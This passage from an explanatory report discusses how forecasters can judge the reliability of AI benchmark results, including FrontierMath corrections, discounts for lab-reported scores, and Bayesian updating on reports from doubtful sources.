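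So readers can be justified in discounting a result even when the published methods are sound, as long as the discount is for things they can't see. The discount should shrink as more is disclosed. If the company had listed all five trials in advance and published every result, readers would have little reason to discount for its interest in the outcome. For the same reason, results from a lab that chooses its benchmarks after seeing the scores warrant a larger discount than those from a tester like CAISI, which fixes its set beforehand.

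The internists were more clearly wrong to rate the company-funded trials as less rigorous, because the descriptions of the methods were equally strong. This is the halo effect in reverse, where a poor impression of the funder lowers the rating of the methods. A forecaster should count a funder's name, like an author's, only once. With a lab's score, the forecaster can first judge the test as described, then separately ask what the lab could have left out.

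### Errors in independent tests

A test can contain serious errors even if the people behind it have no stake in the result. Expert mathematicians wrote and vetted all the problems in FrontierMath, but in May 2026 Epoch AI announced on its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* page that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of them. The corrected version came out on 12 June. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, it fixed 135 problems and removed 12 others, together 42% of the original 350.

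Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that models all scored higher on the new version but ranked similarly. You would expect this if most of the errors caused the grader to reject correct answers. For example, if 42% of the problems on a test can't be marked right whatever the answer, two models that can solve 80% and 40% of properly stated problems would score about 46% and 23%. They would still rank in the same order, but the gap between them would shrink from 40 points to 23, and no model could score above 58%.

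These figures exaggerate the effect if models could still earn points on some faulty problems. But the errors clearly made AI look worse at mathematics than it was. GPT-5.4 Pro had scored 50% on Tiers 1–3 before the correction, and some of the problems it missed were faulty, though a forecaster could easily have thought they were all too hard for it. Treating scores from before and after June 2026 as one series would overstate AI's progress, because part of the jump came from repairing the test.

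The errors also affect the comparison between problems OpenAI had seen and problems it had not. If the 53 withheld problems in Tiers 1–3 contained more mistakes, GPT-5.4 Pro would have scored lower on them for that reason alone.

Smaller changes can also distort a trend. In November 2025 Epoch AI raised its token limit per problem tenfold because models were increasingly running out, but it reran only a selection of recent, strong models. Older models kept their scores from the lower limit. Any that had run out of tokens would look weaker than they were, making later progress look faster.

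In March 2026, METR found an error in its time horizons, and fixing it cut the values for recent models by up to 20%. A 20% cut is about a third of a doubling, so if horizons double every six months, a forecaster using the old value would have put AI about two months ahead of METR's corrected estimate. The error is small compared with the other uncertainties in a time horizon, but it affected recent models most, and those strongly influence the slope of a trend line.

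Labs sometimes look for errors in tests themselves. OpenAI audited the software tests SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro while others were using both to score its models. It knows these tests well, but it could gain from discrediting one on which rivals were ahead. Even if every error it reports is real, an auditor can bias the result by examining only the tasks that its models failed. It will then find correct solutions that the grader rejected but miss wrong solutions that the grader accepted. A forecaster should therefore check how the auditor chose the tasks and whether outsiders agree that its examples are faulty.

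### When a correction counts in a source's favour

A source that admits mistakes can be more reliable than one that never does. Suppose two evaluators have each published 100 scores, ten of them wrong. One finds and corrects eight of its errors, and the other never looks. The first now has two wrong scores and the second still has ten, even though only the first has a record of mistakes.

A correction still means that earlier numbers were wrong, and it may be a sign of more errors to come. If the first evaluator had started with 40 wrong scores and corrected eight, it would have 32 left and would be worse than its rival, which published no corrections. The number of corrections doesn't show how many errors remain. It helps to know how the source searched for errors, whether it applied the fix to every affected score, and whether the fix served its own interests.

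Epoch AI handled its June correction fairly well on these points. It reviewed the whole benchmark, warned readers a month before it had new scores, said how many problems it had changed and kept the old version online. The correction raised scores generally, not just those of OpenAI's models, and Anthropic's Fable 5 led the new ranking with 87% on Tiers 1–3 and 88% on Tier 4. However, the faulty problems had been in use for well over a year by then.

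Epoch AI applied an earlier fix less evenly. In January 2026 it found a mistake in the wording of one Tier 4 problem and reran that problem only for models that had scored above 10% on the tier. Two of them gained a point. Weaker models had no chance to gain it, though on a 48-problem test it could have raised their scores by only about two percentage points. Forecasters can work this out because Epoch AI keeps a dated log of changes with version numbers.

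OpenAI's launch page for GPT-6 Astra had no such log for the scores that changed within a day of release. Astra's own ARC-AGI-3 score had changed before release. Fortune (2026) reports that it was 98.6% in a draft sent to journalists and above 99.9% on the published page. A spokesperson said that OpenAI always verifies its evaluations before publication, so adjustments between a draft and the final version are normal. That reasonably explains the change from the draft, but not the changes made after the page was public. Some of those may have been honest corrections, but readers can't tell without a note of what was wrong. Anyone who copied a score in the afternoon couldn't have known it would change by the next day.

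### Public and private questions

The errors in FrontierMath lasted so long partly because almost nobody could see the problems. Anyone can check the answers in a public benchmark, so thousands of users may notice faults that the test's writers missed. But publishing the problems also raises the risk of contamination, which is why FrontierMath's are unpublished.

Keeping the questions secret limits what the evaluator can explain. Epoch AI's *Evaluating Gemini 2.5 Deep Think's math capabilities* describes how the model fails on harder problems but gives few detailed examples, because they would reveal questions, so readers have to take much of the description on trust.

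Keeping questions private is also difficult. To test a closed model, an evaluator has to send the questions to the developer's servers, where the company could in principle recover them from its records. Another company can host an open model, which keeps the questions from the developer. Epoch AI ran DeepSeek-V3.2 on an outside host for data security, but so many requests failed that it used a random sample of 100 of the 290 problems instead, which made the standard error about 1.7 times as large.

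The answer to a secret question may already be public. GPT-5.4 Pro solved a FrontierMath Tier 4 problem that no model had solved before, apparently by finding a 2011 preprint that let it skip much of the intended work. The problem's author hadn't known about the preprint. FrontierMath allows web searches, and finding the right paper is a useful skill, but the solution is weaker evidence of original mathematical ability than the author intended.

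FrontierMath is awkward for comparing labs because OpenAI has access to part of it, while most others have none. The fairest way to compare OpenAI's models with Anthropic's or Google's is to use only the problems OpenAI has not seen. Tier 4 had only 20 of those before the correction, which also makes this comparison the least precise. The score of a model that solves half of them has a standard error of about 11 percentage points.

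Epoch AI has since tried a different arrangement with a benchmark of unsolved mathematics problems, described on its *FrontierMath* page. Because no solutions exist yet, none can leak into the training data. Labs can pay for access to the programs that check proposed solutions, and Epoch AI promises to offer every lab the same terms, with no exclusive rights. Labs would still be helping to fund a test of their own models, but none would get a private advantage from it. However, the benchmark gives forecasters little information about models that can't yet solve such problems. GPT-5.4 Pro solved none of them, and forecasters can't tell from a score of zero whether a model is close to a solution.

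## How to turn trust in a source into a forecast

A forecaster can use past comparisons between reported scores and reruns to predict the next rerun. If a lab publishes a score of 60%, for example, the forecaster can estimate what an outsider would measure and how far off that estimate might be. When nobody outside the lab can test a claim yet, the forecaster has to judge the claim and its source together instead.

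### Adjusting a reported score

In Donahue's 194 pairs of scores, the developers' figures were on average 5.0 points higher than the independent ones. Someone who knows only that a developer reported 60% should therefore expect an independent rerun to give about 55%.

This estimate could be far off, because the gap varies so much between pairs. SPAR gives a 95% interval of 3.51 to 6.55 for the average gap, which implies a standard error of about 0.78 points. If the pairs are independent, the standard deviation of the individual gaps is:

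$$0.78 \times \sqrt{194} \approx 11$$

A rerun of the 60% result could easily score from 44% to 66%. If the gaps followed a normal distribution, the rerun would have about a two in three chance of exceeding 50% and a one in three chance of exceeding 60%. Because the spread is so wide, deducting five points would only reduce the typical error (the root mean square) from about 12 points to 11.

The real gaps are skewed, so the best single prediction also depends on how the forecaster is scored. In the earlier invented example, a fifth of the scores were 21 points too high and the rest were one point too high, so reruns of a reported 60% would average 55%, with a median of 59%. A forecaster penalised for squared error should predict 55%, even though no rerun would score that, and one penalised for absolute error should predict 59%.

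Chance differences between runs probably explain little of the spread. *Noise Floor Audit for Agent Benchmarks* (2026) reports standard deviations of 0.28 to 1.1 points for plain reruns on the three model services it covers. Most of the 11 points must come from differences in harness, version or budget, or from pairs that Donahue's project mismatched. A forecaster who knows that the evaluator will use the lab's own harness and settings can therefore give a much narrower range.

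The size of the deduction should also depend on the benchmark. For the seven self-reported GPQA Diamond scores that Epoch AI checked, a forecast of no gap would have been off by 1.2 points on average, while a five-point deduction would have been off by 3.9. For Kimi K2 Thinking on SWE-bench Verified, a five-point deduction would have reduced the error, but only to about ten points.

A flat five-point deduction also fails near the ends of the scale. It turns a reported 3% into a negative score, and it turns 98% into 93%, which more than triples the error rate. One alternative is to multiply the odds of a correct answer by a fixed factor. Going from 60% to 55% multiplies the odds by about 0.81, and the same factor turns 98% into 97.6% and 3% into 2.5%. Whether this fits real reruns better is an open question, but it can't produce a score below 0% or above 100%.

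### When the source may be wrong altogether

Some claims come without a score to adjust. For example, a lab might say its unreleased model can finish month-long software projects without help, when a forecaster had previously given this a 10% chance.

Bovens and Hartmann (2002), in *Bayesian Networks and the Problem of Unreliable Instruments*, work out how much a report from a doubtful source should change a belief. They had scientific instruments in mind, but the same mathematics can describe a lab. In their model, a source is either reliable or unreliable, and the person receiving the report doesn't know which. A reliable source accurately reports what its test found, although the test may be an imperfect guide to the claim. An unreliable source reports at random. If $h$ is the probability of the claim before the report, the other inputs are:

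- $r$, the probability that the source is reliable
- $p$, the probability that a reliable source reports the claim if it is true
- $q$, the probability that a reliable source reports the claim if it is false
- $a$, the probability that an unreliable source reports the claim, whether or not it is true

The probability of the claim after the report is:

$$\frac{h\,[pr + a(1-r)]}{h\,[pr + a(1-r)] + (1-h)\,[qr + a(1-r)]}$$

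Suppose the forecaster thinks there is a 70% chance that the lab is reliable. A reliable lab would report the claim 90% of the time if it were true and 5% of the time if it were false. An unreliable lab would report it half the time either way. All of these numbers are invented. The calculation is easiest to follow with 10,000 imaginary claims:

| Claim and source | Number of cases | Share reported | Reports |
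|---|---|---|---|
| True, reliable | 700 | 90% | 630 |
| True, unreliable | 300 | 50% | 150 |
| False, reliable | 6,300 | 5% | 315 |
| False, unreliable | 2,700 | 50% | 1,350 |
| All | 10,000 | | 2,445 |

Of the 2,445 reports, 780 are true, so the probability of the claim rises from 10% to about 32%. Reliable sources made 945 of the 2,445, so trust in the lab falls from 70% to about 39%.

Trust in the lab falls because the claim was unlikely to be true. A reliable lab would report a claim like this only 13.5% of the time, compared with 50% for an unreliable lab, because most such claims are false and a reliable lab seldom reports false claims. With these rates, a report raises the forecaster's trust only if they already thought the claim was more than about 53% likely.

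The likelihood ratio in the next table is the probability of the report if the claim is true divided by its probability if the claim is false. Multiplying the odds of the claim before the report by this ratio gives the odds after it.

| Trust before the report | Chance of a report if true | Chance of a report if false | Likelihood ratio | Claim after the report | Trust after the report |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
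| 30% | 62% | 36.5% | 1.7 | 16% | 10% |
| 70% | 78% | 18.5% | 4.2 | 32% | 39% |
| 90% | 86% | 9.5% | 9.1 | 50% | 71% |

Even complete trust in the lab would raise the probability that the claim is true only to 67%. A reliable lab mistakes just 5% of false claims for true ones, but false claims initially outnumber true ones nine to one.

The coin toss is probably a poor model of an unreliable lab, because companies choose what to announce. If an unreliable lab would make this announcement 90% of the time whether or not the claim is true, the claim's probability rises only to 25%. If the lab would make it 20% of the time, the probability rises to 45%. A forecaster should therefore estimate how likely this lab would have been to make the announcement if its model couldn't do the work.

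The reduced trust of 39% applies to the lab's next claim. A forecaster who used it to judge the same announcement again would count the surprise against the claim twice and get 18% instead of 32%.

Checking a lab's record can change the forecast a lot. Bovens and Hartmann discuss calibrating a doubtful instrument against a more reliable one, and a forecaster can do something similar by comparing the lab's earlier scores with independent reruns. If reliable labs' scores agree with reruns 90% of the time and unreliable labs' scores agree 50% of the time, three agreements in a row raise trust in the lab from 70% to 93%. The lab's announcement would then raise the probability of the claim to about 55% instead of 32%. These agreement rates are also invented, and a lab with a good record on multiple-choice tests might not be as reliable on month-long projects.

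### What a second report adds

Further evidence is less useful if it could be wrong for the same reason as the lab's report. The table starts from the 32% that the forecaster reached with 70% trust.

| New evidence | Claim after the new evidence |
|---|---|
| A news story that repeats the announcement | 32% |
| The lab repeats its own test and gets the same result | 42% |
| A fully trusted outsider gets the same result on the same test | 67% |
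| A fully trusted outsider confirms the claim with a separate test | 89% |

The news story adds no evidence because the newspaper would have printed it whether or not the claim was true. It would add some if the reporter had watched the model do a project.

The 89% figure holds if the separate test also gives a positive result for 90% of true claims and 5% of false ones, and if its errors are unrelated to the lab's. The odds that the claim is true are then 0.47 × 18, or about 8.4. If the outsider uses the lab's test instead, they can confirm that the lab reported the result correctly, but they can't correct a test that measures the wrong thing. The claim's probability then rises no higher than if the forecaster had trusted the lab completely from the start.

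Treating news stories as independent evidence can be a serious mistake. If a forecaster gave each story the same likelihood ratio as the original announcement, two stories would raise the claim's probability from 32% to 89%, as much as a separate test by a trusted outsider would.

A successful separate test also raises trust in the lab from 39% to 74%, slightly higher than before the announcement. If the test fails, the probability of the claim drops to 5% and trust drops to 22%. The psychologist Jens Koed Madsen and his co-authors tested whether people's trust follows this U shape when several sources support an unlikely claim. Participants at first trusted the sources less, then more as further sources agreed. Their trust fell again when they learned that the sources shared a background.

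The 42% for the lab repeating its own test assumes that an unreliable source gives a fresh random answer each time, so consistent answers suggest that it isn't guessing. Under this assumption, Bovens and Hartmann show that two matching reports from one instrument can be stronger evidence than one report each from two equally doubtful instruments. In their example, the probability of the hypothesis rises from 50% to 80% with one instrument and to 77% with two. But the assumption often fails for AI. A lab whose model had memorised the test answers would get the same misleading score every time, so repeating the test would add nothing and the probability of the claim would stay at 32%.

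More good news from the same source can make a claim less likely. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 50% chance that a lab has built an exceptional model and a 50% chance that the lab is reliable. The lab announces that the model has passed a very hard test, which an exceptional model passes 30% of the time and an ordinary model 10%. An unreliable lab would announce a pass 90% of the time, whichever model it had. The announcement raises the probability that the model is exceptional from 50% to 55%, but lowers the probability that the lab is reliable from 50% to 18%. When the lab announces a pass on another equally hard test, the two probabilities fall to 52% and 6%. Two passes would be strong evidence from a reliable lab, but the forecaster now thinks this lab would probably have announced them even if the model were ordinary.

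The forecaster still has to decide what the claim implies for the question. Suppose the forecaster thinks software companies have a 60% chance of cutting hiring next year if the claim about month-long projects is true, and a 20% chance if it is false. The forecast is then 24% before the announcement, 33% after it and 56% after a successful separate test. The forecast changes less than belief in the claim because companies might cut hiring without such a model or keep hiring despite having one.

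### How many independent sources there are

Forecasters may have fewer independent sources than they have published results. Costa examined 71 quantitative results that someone might use to forecast AI progress and found that 52 (73%) came from METR's time horizon programme. The 71 results came from 16 sources, but they were as concentrated as if 1.85 sources had contributed equally.

To get this number, Costa squares each source's share of the results and adds up the squares. The total is 0.542, of which METR alone contributes 0.536. He then divides one by the total. Sixteen equal sources would give 16, and a single source would give one.

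The 52 results may overlap even more than this suggests. Costa's record contains METR's horizons at both 50% and 80% success for 26 systems, or 52 figures. If these are the results he counted, each system appears twice, and METR estimated both figures from its performance on the same tasks.

Any mistake in METR's tasks or methods could affect many of these figures at once, as it did before the correction of March 2026. If the errors in any two of $n$ results have a correlation of $\rho$, their average is only as precise as the average of this many independent results:

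$$\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

With an invented correlation of 0.1, 52 results are equivalent to about 8.5 independent ones. Costa doesn't blame METR for the concentration and says its documentation made his analysis possible. He would like other groups to run similar tests over time so that researchers could estimate each group's bias.

His figures come from one author's selected sample of 62 systems, so the same shares may not apply to AI evaluation as a whole. His label "laboratory releases", which he gives to 54 of the 71 results (76%), could also mislead readers into thinking that AI developers published those results. Only 17 results fall outside the category, so it must include at least 35 of the 52 from METR, an independent evaluator.

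Copied scores create the same problem on a smaller scale. *The novelty exposed* found that most of the technical reports it reviewed took comparison scores from other reports, so one test of a model can supply the score in three labs' tables. A forecaster should trace each figure back to whoever ran the model and count that run once.

### How people respond to doubtful sources

People judge claims and sources together, at least roughly. Collins, Hahn and colleagues (2018), in *The Bi-directional Relationship between Source Characteristics and Message Content*, asked 99 people to rate how convincing various claims were, then told them who had made each one and asked again. For example, a recommendation for a cough remedy came from either a nurse or a drug addict. On average, reliable sources raised the ratings by 1.8 points on a scale from 0 to 10, and unreliable ones lowered them by 0.7.

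In Bovens and Hartmann's model, an unreliable source reports at random, so its report can't lower belief in a claim. Collins and colleagues see the drop in participants' belief as support for a rival model, in which people treat some sources as systematically wrong. The drop could also have occurred because participants had imagined a more credible speaker when they first rated the claims. A forecaster would rarely be justified in treating a lab's announcement as evidence against its claim, since even a boastful lab is probably at least as likely to announce a success when it happened as when it didn't.

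In a companion experiment with 131 people, a plausible claim raised the source's reliability rating by 0.45 points and an implausible one lowered it by 1.1. When Collins and colleagues repeated this with 79 people, the rise was similar, but the fall was only 0.2 points and could have been due to chance.

Lowering trust after a surprising claim makes sense only if the forecaster's expectations were reasonable. Two forecasters might both give a lab 70% trust, but one thinks its claim is 10% likely to be true and the other 60%. After the announcement, the first forecaster's trust falls to 39% and the second's rises to 72%, so they will also disagree about the lab's next claim. If AI is progressing faster than the first forecaster expects, that forecaster will keep losing trust in accurate labs.

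Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid (2026, *Learning from an Unknown DGP*) measured how much people revise their estimates after getting advice of unknown reliability. They showed 377 people 160 photographs each and asked for the probability that the person pictured was over 21. Participants then saw an AI assistant's prediction of whether the person was more likely to be over 21 or not, and could revise their answer. The experiment produced 60,252 pairs of answers.

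People who were very confident in their answer changed it a lot when the advice contradicted it and hardly at all when the advice agreed. Those who had given a probability of 10% or less raised it from 2.5% to 31.8% on average when the assistant said "over 21". Those who had given slightly less than 50% changed their answer by only about eight points.

Bayes' rule would give almost the opposite pattern. The assistant said "over 21" for about 83% of people who were over 21 and 30% of those who weren't, a likelihood ratio of 2.8. An "over 21" answer should therefore raise an estimate of 2.5% to about 7%, and one of 45% to about 69%. Large moves from extreme answers may still have been partly sensible. Participants took about four seconds over their first answer and were often wrong, so an answer of 2.5% was probably too confident. A forecaster who makes a large revision after a surprising result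 may also be correcting an earlier forecast that was too extreme.

Kovach and colleagues told about half the participants how accurate the assistant was, including the 83% figure, but these participants adjusted their answers in much the same way as the others. Telling forecasters how often a lab's scores hold up may therefore not be enough to make them use that information well.

People can also be slow to revise their trust in a source. Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026), in *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human–AI Interaction*, had 240 people use a simulated AI to check grammar, plan travel and answer questions about images. As participants saw which answers were right, they revised their estimates of the AI's accuracy in the right direction, but only about half as much as Bayes' rule requires. They also carried some of their trust from one task to the next. Someone whose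 estimate was ten points higher at the end of one task started the next about three to four points higher.

Biswas and colleagues expected fully rational users to start afresh with each task, but some carry-over seems reasonable, because a system that is good at one thing is often good at others. However, forecasters may trust a lab's coding scores too much because its mathematics scores are well confirmed, even though the harness matters much more in coding tests. The paper also describes earlier research in which a few visible errors reduced trust in an algorithm by more than Bayes' rule would justify. Forecasters could similarly lose too much trust in an evaluator that publishes its corrections.

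### When a simple rule is better

A formula makes a forecaster's assumptions explicit, but it doesn't make them accurate. Two forecasters could read the same announcement and choose these inputs:

| Input | Cautious forecaster | Trusting forecaster |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the claim beforehand | 5% | 20% |
| Trust in the source | 50% | 90% |
| Reliable source reports a true claim | 80% | 95% |
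| Reliable source reports a false claim | 10% | 2% |
| Unreliable source reports the claim | 60% | 30% |
| Probability of the claim afterwards | 10% | 82% |

None of these inputs is absurd, so a result such as 32% can look much more precise than it is. If all five are guesses, a simple rule may be about as accurate, and it is harder to adjust towards the answer the forecaster wants.

*Knowledge through social networks* describes one rule, which is to assume that an unknown source is right about two thirds of the time. If a forecaster had thought a claim 10% likely, hearing it from such a source would raise that to about 18%. The alternative is to infer the source's reliability from how plausible its claim seems. With a fixed assumption, a forecaster with mistaken expectations won't lose trust in an accurate source, but also won't detect a bad one. One compromise is to keep the fixed figure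 until several of the source's claims have been independently tested, then use the source's track record instead.

Following the better source can also beat combining two sources by intuition. In the experiment by Kovach and colleagues, participants were on the right side of 50% in 62% of cases before the assistant's advice and 66% after. The assistant was right in 76% of cases, so most participants would have done better by copying it, though they couldn't be sure of that at the time, particularly if they weren't told its accuracy.

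If a good independent score exists, a forecaster can often use it and ignore the lab's figure. This is like take-the-best, a rule for choosing between options using only the most reliable cue that separates them. The lab's score still helps if the independent run was small or had technical faults.

Explicit calculation is more useful when its inputs come from counts, such as how often a lab's past scores matched reruns. It also helps when several reports share a source or when a result contradicts a very confident forecast, since intuition did badly in both situations. Even when the inputs are guesses, a forecaster can vary them one at a time to see what is worth investigating. In the running example, raising trust in the lab from 70% to 90% raises the claim's probability from 32% to 50%, while a separate test moves it to 89% or 5%, depending on the result, so looking for such a test is probably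 a better use of time than refining the trust estimate.

### Keeping a record of trust

"I trust this lab" can't be right or wrong until the forecaster turns it into a prediction. The simplest way is to predict what an independent rerun will find, write the prediction down before the rerun appears, and compare the two. An entry could look like this:

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Reported result | 60% on a software repair benchmark |
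| What will count as the rerun | The first score that a named evaluator publishes for the released model within six months |
| Predicted score | 57%, with an 80% chance of being between 42% and 62% |
| Yes-or-no prediction | 70% chance that the rerun is at least 50% |
| Main reason | The lab used its own harness and has not published it |

Naming the evaluator in advance stops the forecaster from later choosing the rerun that best fits the prediction. The entry should also give the benchmark's version and the expected harness. Otherwise, the forecaster could wrongly blame the lab for a large gap caused by a change in the test.

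Suppose the rerun gives 52%. The prediction was five points too high, but the score fell within the range. The yes-or-no prediction has a squared error of $(1-0.7)^2 = 0.09$. If the rerun had given 45%, the squared error would have been 0.49. This rule rewards forecasters for stating their true beliefs, since one who believes 70% expects an average squared error of 0.21 for saying so and 0.25 for claiming 90%. Costa recommends rules of this kind for testing AI forecasts, along with checking how often outcomes fall within the stated ranges. About eight in ten outcomes should fall inside 80% ranges. If the ranges were right, five or fewer of ten independent outcomes would fall inside them only about 3% of the time, so that result would suggest the ranges are too narrow.

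Many predictions will never be resolved, because most scores come from only one party. A forecaster can choose models that an evaluator usually tests, but these tend to be prominent, so the record may be little help in judging obscure developers. Forecasters should keep unresolved predictions in the record to show how much of their trust remains untested.

A forecaster needs a long record to rank labs by reliability. If gaps vary with a standard deviation of 11 points, it takes about 40 reruns from each of two labs before a five-point difference between their average gaps is clearly larger than chance would produce. Gaps on a single benchmark with a standard set-up vary much less, so a forecaster can learn which kinds of test produce large gaps sooner than they can learn which labs do.

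The forecaster should also record what a simple rule would have predicted each time. In the example, deducting five points from the reported 60% would have given 55%, which is closer to 52% than the forecaster's 57%. One case could be luck, but if the rule still has the smaller average error after 30 reruns, the forecaster would do better to use it.
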